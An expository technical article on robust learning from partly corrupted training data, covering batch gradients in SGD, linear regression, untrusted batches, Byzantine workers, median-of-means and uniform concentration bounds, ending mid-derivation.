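# Concentration of Batch Gradients When Some Training Data Is Corrupted

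## Batches, gradients and kinds of corruption

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for fitting a machine-learning model to data. It changes the model's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction determined by an average over a batch, which is a limited number of data points. The method works because these averages are usually close to the average over unlimited data. Anyone who controls part of the training data can distort them. Learning can still succeed if the uncorrupted batches agree closely enough with one another, because any corrupted batches that shift the overall average a lot must then lie far from the rest, and an algorithm can detect them. *Concentration bounds* are theorems that establish how closely the uncorrupted batches are likely to agree, by showing that an empirical quantity is close to its expected value with high probability.

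### One step of SGD

Write $w$ for the model's parameters, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $f_i(w)$ for the loss on the $i$-th data point, a number that grows as the model's prediction for that point gets worse. The gradient $\nabla f_i(w)$ is the vector of the loss's $d$ partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At the current $w$ this vector is the *sample gradient* of point $i$. The *batch gradient* is the average of the sample gradients of the $n$ points in one batch, and an SGD step moves $w$ a short way against it:

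$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g(w), \qquad g(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_i(w).$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number that the user picks. When all $n$ points are independent draws from the true distribution, every sample gradient has the same expected value, and so does their average. The step is then in the right direction on average, with a random error that tends to shrink as $n$ grows. A training run repeats this step many times, each time at a new $w$.

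### Linear regression as the running example

In linear regression all of these quantities have short formulas. Each data point is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a vector of $d$ features (facts about a film, say) and $y$ is a number to predict from them (a viewer's rating). The true distribution obeys

$$y = w^* \cdot x + \xi,$$

with an unknown true parameter $w^*$ and a random label noise $\xi$. The squared loss is $(w\cdot x - y)^2/2$. By the chain rule the sample gradient is $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$: the prediction error, or residual, times the feature vector. Substituting the formula for $y$ gives

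$$(w\cdot x - y)\,x = x x^\top (w - w^*) - \xi x .$$

If $\xi$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$, the last term averages to zero, and the mean sample gradient under the true distribution is $\Sigma (w - w^*)$, where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$ is the second-moment matrix of $x$. The mean gradient is therefore linear in the error $w - w^*$. For example, in one dimension with $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$ and $w^* = 2$, the mean gradient at $w = 0$ is $-2$. On average, a step of size $0.1$ from there moves $w$ to $0.2$, and each later step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to $w^*$.

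The bounds depend on assumptions about the good data. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) rescales the features so that the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is 1, then makes the following assumptions.

*Hypercontractivity* of the features means that for some constant $C$ and every direction $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(x\cdot u)^4] \le C\,\big(\mathbb{E}[(x \cdot u)^2]\big)^2 .$$

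This condition rules out features that are almost always zero and occasionally very large. Take a feature that equals $\pm 1/\sqrt{q}$ with probability $q$ and zero otherwise. Its second moment is 1 and its fourth moment is $1/q$, so a feature that is nonzero in one sample out of a million requires $C$ to be at least a million. For a Gaussian feature with mean zero, $C = 3$ is enough. The fourth moment matters because the sample gradient contains two factors of $x$, so its variance contains four.

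A bounded *condition number* means that the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is at most a constant multiple $C_3$ of the smallest. This rules out directions in which the features hardly vary. For example, if $x$ lists a person's height in both centimetres and inches, raising one of the corresponding entries of $w$ and lowering the other can leave every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data can determine $w^*$. Under the bound, the mean gradient has length at least $\|w - w^*\|/C_3$, so a small mean gradient implies a small error.

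The label noise must have mean zero, be independent of $x$, and have variance at most $\sigma^2$. This excludes labels that are systematically wrong for certain inputs and noise with infinite variance, but allows occasional large errors. If a higher moment of the noise is also bounded, Das and colleagues can use that bound to reduce the number of batches they need. They add one technical condition, $\|x\| \le C_1\sqrt{d}$ for a constant $C_1$, which excludes even Gaussian features unless they are truncated.

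*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes hypercontractivity, together with the assumption that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, as common in robust regression. All these conditions apply only to the good samples, and the corrupted samples can be arbitrary.

### Where the corruption sits

Suppose that $m$ sources each supply a batch of $n$ data points. A *good batch* consists of $n$ independent draws from the true distribution, and $G$ is the set of good batches. An *adversarial batch* is one whose contents an adversary may choose freely, even after seeing the good batches. A batch with even one false data point counts as adversarial. A fraction $\alpha$ of the batches are good and the remaining fraction $\varepsilon = 1 - \alpha$ are adversarial, but the learner does not know which are which.

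Crowd-sourced data also come in batches, since each worker submits a set of answers. Futurism, citing internal documents that Inc obtained, reported that between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors filled a Scale AI programme for training Google's AI systems with spam, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text. A guarantee against the worst possible batch applies whether such a contractor is malicious or lazy. It is also plausible to assume that corrupted batches can be coordinated. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* deals with workers who pass off a language model's answers as their own, and workers who consult the same model will tend to make the same mistakes.

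Corruption can also affect individual samples scattered through the data. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) uses the standard definition, bounded contamination, under which an adversary replaces a fixed fraction of the training set arbitrarily, including both features and labels. Scraped web text is the natural example, because datasets built by scraping and automated filtering often mix the target population with something else (Gligić and Farahi, 2026, *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*). People have also long manipulated web content on purpose. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) describes a campaign of planted links that, by September 2006, had made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure". A learner can still treat each website as a source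 if the crawl keeps documents grouped by site, but not after the documents have been shuffled together and their site labels removed.

In distributed training, the learner may never see the data. Federated learning, for example, trains one model on data that stay on many phones or servers, which send back only summaries such as gradients. A *Byzantine worker* is a machine in such a system that may send any vector in place of its gradient. Qiao and Valiant give the example of phone keyboards. Millions of people type on them, but no one person types enough to train a good auto-correct, and a few of the phones may belong to saboteurs or people attempting a publicity stunt.

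At a single parameter $w$, a Byzantine worker is no stronger than an adversarial batch. In linear regression, an adversary can produce any nonzero vector $v$ as its batch gradient by filling the batch with copies of the data point $x = v$, $y = w\cdot v - 1$. The residual is then 1 and the gradient is exactly $v$. But the data stay fixed while $w$ moves, so at another parameter $w'$ the same batch has the gradient $\big((w'-w)\cdot v + 1\big)\,v$, which the adversary cannot change. A Byzantine worker can choose a new vector at every step. The learner also cannot see a Byzantine worker's individual samples, so it cannot limit their residuals one by one.

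In the remaining case, a single learner receives a stream of gradients and takes a step after each one, while an adversary replaces some of them. A keyboard model that updates continually on incoming text would face this problem if a group tried to influence its suggestions. The learner cannot compare several gradients at the same $w$, because $w$ changes before the next gradient arrives.

Definitions also differ in how much the adversary knows. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2026) uses strong contamination, in which the adversary sees all the honestly drawn data before deciding what to overwrite. In *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026), each batch instead comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other batches. That adversary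 can treat every batch differently but cannot react to the good samples that were drawn. The definition of an adversarial batch above uses strong contamination.

### The same one per cent, scattered or gathered

Take 1,000 sources with 256 samples each, and let 1% of the 256,000 samples be corrupt. If the corrupt samples lie scattered at random and the learner draws mini-batches of 256 from the shuffled pool, a mini-batch contains 2.56 of them on average. The probability that it contains none is

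$$0.99^{256} \approx 0.076,$$

so only about 8% of the mini-batches are clean. At a corruption rate of 0.1% the figure is $0.999^{256} \approx 0.77$. Now let the same 2,560 corrupt samples come from 10 of the 1,000 sources, and let the learner keep each source's data together. Then 990 batches, or 99%, are clean.

Larger batches widen the gap. With 1,024 samples per mini-batch and 1% scattered corruption, about three mini-batches in 100,000 are clean, while the share of clean source batches stays at 99%. A random split is also unlikely to confine scattered corruption to a few large batches. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) proves that if the parts are large enough (the required size grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$), then with high probability none of them has a corrupted fraction much above $\varepsilon$.

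A mini-batch with two or three false samples out of 256 can be as bad for gradients as a wholly false one, because real-valued data have no built-in limit and replacing even a few samples can move the batch's mean any distance. Aliakbarpour and colleagues contrast this with frequency tables, where replacing a small fraction of a batch's samples changes the table by a correspondingly small amount. In the scattered case, an algorithm that evaluates whole mini-batches would have only a small minority of good batches ($\alpha \approx 0.08$), although 99% of the samples are fine, so it does better to evaluate samples individually.

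Doing so increases the error, and the same work quantifies the increase for estimating a mean when the variance is at most 1 in every direction. Given enough data, and ignoring constants, the best achievable error is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if an adversary controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of individual samples and $\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$ if it controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of whole batches. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 256$, these errors are 0.1 and about 0.006, a factor of 16 apart. But once every otherwise good batch also contains at least one corrupt sample, the error from scattered samples dominates, and the benefit of the batches largely disappears.

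*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) uses two coins to show what scattered corruption can hide. One coin always lands heads, and the other lands tails 1% of the time. An adversary who controls 1% of single tosses can turn them to tails, which makes the first coin look just like the second, however long the experiment runs. If the tosses instead come in batches of 256 and the adversary controls 1% of the batches, at least 99% of the first coin's batches are still all heads. For the second coin the share is about 8%, by the same power $0.99^{256}$, and the adversary can raise it by about one percentage point at most, so anyone who looks at whole batches can tell the coins apart.

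### How the batch model reached regression

Qiao and Valiant introduced the model, which they called untrusted batches, for learning a discrete distribution, such as the distribution of words people mean by a given typo. They proved that the unavoidable error falls as the batches grow. Their methods were too slow for large problems, however, and they left open what to do when good batches are a minority. Jain and Orlitsky gave the first polynomial-time estimator that needs only the minimum number of batches, then extended the model to continuous distributions and to classification in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020).

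Das and colleagues then extended the work to regression, in the case where only a minority of batches are good. Theoretical evidence suggested that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem from single samples, and they showed that batches make it tractable. Their method uses batch gradients in place of the frequencies used in the earlier papers. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that $n = 1$ is the single-sample problem again, while a batch with many more samples than the dimension $d$ is enough to estimate $w^*$ by itself. Thirty film ratings from one viewer are an intermediate case. They are far too few to fit a model with hundreds of parameters, but enough to check whether that viewer's gradient is consistent with everyone else's.

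## Why a plain average of gradients is unreliable

A plain average can be inaccurate even on clean data, because one rare, very large sample can dominate a batch. An adversary can also corrupt the average with one batch of extreme values or with many batches that look ordinary. We can calculate the errors for one-dimensional linear regression with $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$ at $w = w^*$. The true mean gradient there is zero and each sample gradient is $-\xi x$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, so any nonzero average is error.

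### Large errors in honest data

A distribution has *heavy tails* if very large values are common enough that only a few of its low moments are finite. The assumptions on the label noise allow this, since they bound only its variance. With the variance alone, Chebyshev's inequality gives the standard bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of $n$ sample gradients lies within

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\delta}}$$

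of its mean. For Gaussian sample gradients the distance is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}$, which grows far more slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. With $\sigma = 1$, $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.001$, Chebyshev's bound is 3.16, while the exact Gaussian figure is 0.33.

Chebyshev's inequality is nearly tight here. Catoni (2010) proved in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* that for some distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the plain average errs by almost $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$ with probability $\delta$. For these numbers, one such distribution has $x = \pm 1$ and noise $\xi$ that is zero except in one sample out of 100,000, where it is $+316$ or $-316$ with equal probability. The variance is 1. About one batch in a thousand contains a sample with nonzero noise, and the gradient of that batch is 3.16 or $-3.16$.

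The problem cannot be seen from the mean squared error, which is $\sigma^2/n$ for every distribution with this variance, Gaussian or not. By the central limit theorem, the average becomes approximately Gaussian as $n$ grows, but in this example only once $n$ is well above 100,000. Small failure probabilities matter in training because an event of probability 0.001 happens about once among a thousand good batches, and it can happen again at every new $w$.

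Other estimators do much better than the plain average. In Catoni's estimator, the influence of a large value grows only logarithmically with its size. If the learner knows the variance, the estimator's error bound stays close to the bound for Gaussian data. The table gives the bounds for $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 100$.

| $\delta$ | Plain average, finite variance only | Plain average, Gaussian samples | Catoni's estimator, finite variance only |
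|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 3.16 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) shows that no estimator can guarantee an error below $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ for all distributions with finite variance, so there is little room for further improvement.

### One corrupted batch

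Even when the good data is well behaved, an adversary who controls one of the $m$ batches can move the average arbitrarily far. If that batch's gradient is $M$, it adds $M/m$ to the average, and the adversary can choose any $M$.

Suppose that $w^* = 2$ and that one of 1,000 batches consists of copies of the data point $x = 1$, $y = -7000$. Ignoring random error, the good batches have gradient $w - 2$ and the corrupted one has gradient $w + 7000$. The average is

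$$0.999\,(w-2) + 0.001\,(w+7000) = w + 5.002,$$

so SGD on the averaged gradients settles near $-5$ instead of 2.

Giving the batches unequal weights does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no update rule based on a linear combination of the workers' vectors tolerates a single Byzantine worker. The reason is short. If the rule computes $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i$ and worker $j$ has a nonzero weight $\lambda_j$, that worker can send

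$$g_j = \frac{1}{\lambda_j}\Big(u - \sum_{i\neq j}\lambda_i g_i\Big)$$

and the result is exactly $u$, for any $u$ the worker likes.

Statisticians measure an estimator's vulnerability to corrupted data by its *breakdown point*, the smallest proportion of corrupted observations that can push the estimate to infinity. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives a breakdown point of $1/(N+1)$, the worst possible value, for the average of $N$ observations and $1/2$ for the median.

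### Corruption inside the normal spread

A learner can easily spot a gradient of 7,000 among gradients of ordinary size, so a careful adversary will avoid sending one. A good batch gradient has variance $\sigma^2/n$, because the errors of its $n$ independent samples partly cancel. Suppose the adversary controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batches and places all of their gradients at a distance $t$ from the true mean, on the same side. The average then shifts by $\varepsilon t$, and the variance across all batches becomes

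$$(1-\varepsilon)\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,t^2 .$$

A learner who knows $\sigma$ only roughly has to tolerate some excess variance. If it accepts about double the normal amount, the adversary can choose $t \approx \sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$, and the hidden shift is

$$\varepsilon t \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{n}} .$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, good batch gradients have standard deviation 0.1. Corrupted ones placed 0.33 from the true mean raise the variance from 0.01 to 0.019 and shift the average by 0.033. Increasing the number of batches from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the random error of the average from about 0.003 to 0.0003, but the shift stays at 0.033.

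A learner that could assume Gaussian tails would detect the attack, because a tenth of the batches lie more than 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about one in 2,000 for a Gaussian. But no algorithm can rule out the shift if it assumes only finite variance, as a comparison of two populations shows.

Let $x = 1$ in every sample, fix some $w$, and compare two populations. In the all-zero population, every label fits $w$ exactly, so every sample gradient is zero and $w^* = w$. In the skewed population, one sample in a thousand has a gradient of 31.6 and the rest have zero, so the variance is about 1, the mean gradient is 0.032, and $w^* = w - 0.032$. About 90% of batches of 100 from the skewed population contain only zeros, and nearly all the others contain one large value, which gives a batch gradient of 0.316. An adversary who controls 10% of the batches can make the all-zero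 population produce the same data. The learner then cannot tell the two populations apart, so any estimate of $w^*$ is off by at least 0.016 in one of the two cases. The same construction works for any $\varepsilon$ and $n$ if the large value is $\sigma\sqrt{n/\varepsilon}$ and has probability $\varepsilon/n$. The mean is then $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$, which Aliakbarpour and colleagues give as the best achievable rate.

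Regression algorithms can reach this rate when most batches are good. Das and colleagues point out that an existing algorithm for single samples can be run on batch gradients instead. If $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/C_3^2$, where $C_3$ is the bound on the condition number, the algorithm then estimates $w^*$ to within a constant times $C_3\,\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$.

Researchers test distributed training with attacks of this kind. In the "a little is enough" attack, which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) credits to Baruch and colleagues, the Byzantine workers know the honest gradients and the server's aggregation rule. They send the honest mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, choosing the multiple between $-2$ and $2$ that moves the server's result furthest. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that the resulting shift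 can be substantial in neural-network training because stochastic gradients there tend to have large variance. This is consistent with the hidden shift being proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the spread of the good batches. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) therefore tries to reduce the noise in the honest workers' gradients as well as combining them robustly.

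### When honest batches are the outliers

Heavy tails and hidden attackers are harder to deal with together. Suppose there are 1,000 batches of 100 samples, and the good data has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 plus the rare errors of $\pm 316$. Suppose also that 100 of the batches are adversarial, with gradients 0.33 from the true mean. On average, about one of the 900 good batches contains a rare error, which puts its gradient roughly 3 from the mean, nearly ten times as far as any adversarial gradient. But that good batch changes the average by only about 0.003, while the adversarial batches together shift it by 0.033.

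A learner that discards the farthest batches will therefore lose the honest outlier before it reaches most of the attackers. Lowering the cutoff to remove the attackers too can cause about as much error as the attack itself. In the skewed population above, the honest batches with gradients near 0.316 account for the whole mean, so a cutoff at 0.3 causes an error of 0.032. Clipping large sample gradients makes the honest batches more predictable, but it needs a well-chosen threshold. Assuming Gaussian tails is also risky, since *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi, 2026) reports that the tail law of gradient noise in deep learning is still under debate.

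### Median-of-means

The *median-of-means* estimator divides the data into blocks, averages within each block, and takes the median of the block averages. However extreme a block's average is, it counts as only one value above or below the median.

Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof that the median of batch gradients works for heavy tails. Let the blocks in the proof be $m$ good batches of $n$ samples each. By Chebyshev's inequality, each batch gradient lies within $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ of the true mean with probability at least $3/4$. The median can be farther away only if at least half of the batch gradients are. Each is farther away with probability at most $1/4$, so the probability that at least half are is at most $e^{-m/8}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a count of independent events exceeds its expected value by a given amount.

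To reach a chosen confidence with $N$ samples in total, Lugosi and Mendelson use $8\log(1/\delta)$ blocks, rounded up, and obtain an error of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{N}} .$$

For $\sigma = 1$, $N = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, median-of-means uses 56 blocks and has an error of at most 0.047, while Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 0.10 for the plain average. At $\delta = 0.000001$, the bound is 0.067 for median-of-means and 3.16 for the plain average. Unlike Catoni's estimator, median-of-means does not require knowing $\sigma$.

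The median of the block means also tolerates corruption as long as fewer than half of the blocks contain any. Once half of them do, an adversary can move the median anywhere, and *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the overall share of corrupt samples may still be very small. With 1,000 blocks of 256 samples, an adversary needs only one false sample in each of 500 blocks, which is about 0.2% of the data.

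The placement of the corruption therefore matters again. The learner can use each source as a block if the 2,560 false samples of the earlier example come from only 10 sources. But if they are scattered, most blocks of that size are corrupt and the method fails, so the learner needs smaller blocks. The theorem in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) requires more than twice as many blocks as corrupt samples, which here means more than 5,120 blocks of fewer than 50 samples each.

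Their error bound also covers whole corrupted batches, if each batch gradient counts as one observation with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and each block combines a few batches. For $\varepsilon \le 0.4$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is then at most

$$C\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

for a constant $C$. The first term vanishes as the number of batches grows, and the second is the hidden shift. In one dimension, then, median-of-means achieves the best possible rate under finite variance, although the constant in the proof is large.

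Lighter tails help the median of block averages less than they help other methods. De Juan and Mazuelas show that when tails fall off at least exponentially, this median's error from corruption can still be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ standard deviations, whereas a trimmed mean, which drops or limits the largest and smallest values, achieves $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The larger error comes from skewed data, where the median of the block averages differs from their mean.

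### What changes in many dimensions

A gradient usually has many coordinates, and the simplest extension takes the median of each coordinate separately. When the data are heavy-tailed but not corrupted, this increases the error bound fairly little. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$, Lugosi and Mendelson's bound for the coordinate-wise version is of order $\sigma\sqrt{d\log(d/\delta)/N}$, compared with $\sigma\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/N}$ for the plain average of Gaussian data. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the first is about 4 times the second, ignoring constants.

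Corruption causes a much larger error. Suppose good batch gradients are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, and the adversary adds batches that make up 10% of the total, all with very large positive values in every coordinate. Each coordinate's median then moves from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the good values, a shift of 0.014. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) bounds the shift in any single direction by about $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\varepsilon$ standard deviations when the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ is small. But the adversary can shift all $d$ coordinates at once, so the error vector has length $0.014\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.14 for 100 coordinates and 1.4 for 10,000.

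The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the batch gradients, can also grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ if the outliers all lie in the same direction, according to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019). The Tukey median, which takes every direction into account, avoids the factor $\sqrt{d}$ for Gaussian data, but *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states that the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in $d$.

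Discarding distant batches also becomes less effective as $d$ grows. With 10,000 coordinates, the good batch gradients in this example lie about 10 from their mean, because small errors in all the coordinates add up. The adversary can shift the average by 1 by placing its batches 10 away along a single direction, no farther out than the good ones. But the good batches have a variance of only 0.01 along that direction, and the attack raises the variance across all batches to about 9, so a learner that measures the variance in each direction can detect the corrupted batches.

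## How averaging within a good batch reduces its variance

Detecting excess variance among batch gradients requires knowing how much variance the good batches produce by themselves. Averaging within each batch keeps this variance small, but in regression it also depends on how far the current $w$ is from $w^*$. A guarantee for every $w$ an algorithm might reach takes far more data than a guarantee for one $w$, unless the gradients are modified first.

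### The factor of 1/n

Suppose the sample gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$ in a good batch have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $V$, so that the variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top V u$. Their average also has mean $\mu$, and its covariance matrix is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(g_i,g_j) = \frac{V}{n}.$$

The $n$ terms with $i=j$ each equal $V$, and independence makes the others zero. The variance therefore falls by a factor of $n$ in every direction, whatever the dimension.

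The variance of $V/n$ depends heavily on the samples being independent. Suppose a viewer's mood affects all of their film ratings, which gives the sample gradients a correlation of 0.01. The variance of an average of 100 samples is then $(1 + 99 \times 0.01)/100$ times that of one sample, or about twice $V/n$. No batch size brings this factor below 0.01. The definition of a good batch excludes such dependence, but real sources may not satisfy it.

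### Why the variance grows away from the true parameter

In linear regression the sample gradient is $xx^\top(w-w^*) - \xi x$, and its component along $u$ is

$$\big(x\cdot(w-w^*)\big)(x\cdot u) - \xi\,(x\cdot u).$$

The mean square of this component is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot(w-w^*))^2(x\cdot u)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot u)^2\big],$$

because the cross term contains the factor $\mathbb{E}[\xi] = 0$. The second term is at most $\sigma^2$, since the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is 1. For the first term, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and then hypercontractivity give

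$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot(w-w^*))^4\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot u)^4\big]} \;\le\; C\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot(w-w^*))^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot u)^2\big] \;\le\; C\,\|w-w^*\|^2 .$$

A variance is never larger than the mean square, so the variance of a sample gradient is at most $\sigma^2 + C\|w-w^*\|^2$ in every direction. For a batch gradient the bound is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + C\,\|w-w^*\|^2}{n}.$$

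*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) derives the same bound for single samples, with an extra factor of 4 because its squared loss has no factor of $1/2$.

When the features are Gaussian with $\Sigma = I$, a sample gradient has mean $\|w-w^*\|$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 2\|w-w^*\|^2$ along the direction of $w-w^*$. Its standard deviation is therefore more than $\sqrt{2}$ times its mean, however far $w$ is from $w^*$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\|w-w^*\| = 10$, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 14.2. Averaging over a batch of 100 leaves the mean at 10 and reduces the standard deviation to 1.42.

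The learner cannot evaluate the bound directly because $\|w-w^*\|$ is unknown. Sever is an algorithm that alternates between fitting a model and removing samples whose gradients lie far out in one direction. For regression, it starts from a region that contains $w^*$ and uses the region's radius in place of $\|w-w^*\|$. Each run returns a point nearer to $w^*$, so the next run can search a smaller region with a tighter bound. The radius at least halves each time until it is comparable to the final error.

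### The condition on the good batches

So far the bounds describe the true distribution, but an algorithm only has the finite set $G$, mixed with adversarial batches. Write $g_b(w)$ for the gradient of batch $b$ at $w$. Robust algorithms need the following inequality to hold for every unit vector $u$ and every $w$, with a constant $c$ that does not depend on the dimension:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b\in G}\Big(u\cdot\big(g_b(w)-\Sigma(w-w^*)\big)\Big)^2 \;\le\; c\;\frac{\sigma^2+\|w-w^*\|^2}{n}.$$

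Das and colleagues use a condition of this form for clipped gradients.

The left side measures deviations from the true mean gradient $\Sigma(w-w^*)$, which the learner does not know, rather than from the average over $G$. It therefore equals the variance of the good batch gradients along $u$ plus the squared error of their average along $u$. The inequality bounds both terms, so the good batch gradients are close to one another and their average is close to the true mean gradient.

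If we choose a single $w$ and a single $u$ before seeing the data, the condition is easy to satisfy, because the left side is an average of $|G|$ independent quantities, each with expected value at most $(\sigma^2 + C\|w-w^*\|^2)/n$, and the law of large numbers applies. It is harder to prove a uniform bound, one that holds for all $w$ and all $u$ at once.

### Why the bound must hold at every parameter

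Training algorithms usually compute gradients on the same batches at many values of $w$, and each new $w$ depends on earlier computations on those batches. The sample gradients in a good batch are therefore no longer independent draws at a fixed parameter.

The adversary makes this worse because its batches help determine the algorithm's next $w$. Suppose the inequality fails with probability only one in a million at any given $w$ chosen in advance. After seeing the data, an adversary can still look for values of $w$ where the inequality fails and try to steer the algorithm towards one of them.

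Su and Xu (2018) address this problem in *Securing Distributed Machine Learning in High Dimensions*. In their federated learning model, each worker computes a gradient on all of its local data in every round, and the adversary can take over different workers in each round. They point out that successive parameters and gradients depend on each other, and that a proof cannot correct for this dependence because Byzantine workers may behave arbitrarily, so nobody can specify its form. Su and Xu instead prove concentration at all parameters simultaneously, which covers any rule for choosing $w$. Fresh batches at every step would remove the dependence but require much more data.

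An earlier uniform bound that Su and Xu considered using assumes that gradients have tails as light as a Gaussian's. Even the simplest linear regression violates this assumption, because the sample gradient contains products of two features, and a product of two Gaussian variables has heavier tails than either one. Su and Xu therefore had to prove a new inequality for gradients with these heavier tails.

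### Any half of the good batches is accurate

An algorithm that removes suspicious batches will also remove some good ones, and an adversary can influence which ones. The good batches that remain must still have an accurate average gradient. The uniform condition guarantees this for every subset $G'$ that contains at least half of $G$.

To see why, fix $w$ and $u$ and let $Z_b$ be the squared deviation of batch $b$ in the sum above. No $Z_b$ is negative, so the sum over $G'$ is at most the sum over $G$. Dividing by $|G'| \ge |G|/2$ gives

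$$\frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{b\in G'} Z_b \;\le\; \frac{2}{|G|}\sum_{b\in G} Z_b \;\le\; 2c\,\frac{\sigma^2+\|w-w^*\|^2}{n}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average deviation is at most the square root of the average squared deviation:

$$\left|\,u\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{b\in G'} g_b(w) - \Sigma(w-w^*)\Big)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{2c\,\frac{\sigma^2+\|w-w^*\|^2}{n}}.$$

This inequality holds for every unit vector $u$, including the one that points along the error, so its right side also bounds the length of the error vector. Das and colleagues prove the corresponding lemma for clipped gradients, although their printed formula omits a square root over the term that depends on $w-w^*$.

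The dimension does not appear in the bound. Suppose the data is Gaussian with $\Sigma = I$, $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 100$, that $w = w^*$, and that there are enough good batches for $c$ to be close to 1. Then the average of any half of the good batch gradients is within about 0.14 of the true gradient. A single good batch gradient can be much farther away in high dimensions, but the errors of different batches point in different directions, so no half can be chosen whose errors all align. For a given direction, the worst half is the one with the largest values along it, and its error in that direction is about 0.08.

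Das and colleagues need the case of one half because their algorithm gives each batch a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or discarding it. As long as the good batches retain three quarters of their total weight, at least half of them have weight $1/2$ or more. If fewer than half did, the total would be below $\tfrac12|G|\cdot 1 + \tfrac12|G|\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac34|G|$.

If the algorithm wrongly discards a fraction $\delta$ of the good batches, then by the same argument those batches contributed at most $\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{c(\sigma^2+\|w-w^*\|^2)/n}$ to the error of the average. At $w = w^*$ this is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta/n}$, about the same as the shift that an adversary controlling a fraction $\delta$ of the batches can cause without being detected. Removing a few good batches along with the bad ones therefore does no more damage, up to a constant, than the corruption that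 no algorithm can rule out.

### Why unmodified gradients need about d² samples

All of this assumes the uniform condition, which fails for the plain gradients of the squared loss unless the total number of good samples, $n|G|$, is at least of order $d^2$.

Let $\Sigma = I$, so that a typical feature vector has length about $\sqrt{d}$, and pick one sample $x_1$ from a good batch. Place $w$ at a distance $r$ from $w^*$ in the direction of $x_1$, and measure the variance along the same direction:

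$$w-w^* = r\,\frac{x_1}{\sqrt d}, \qquad u = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt d}.$$

Ignoring label noise, the component of this sample's gradient along $u$ is

$$\big(x_1\cdot(w-w^*)\big)(x_1\cdot u) = r\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt d = rd,$$
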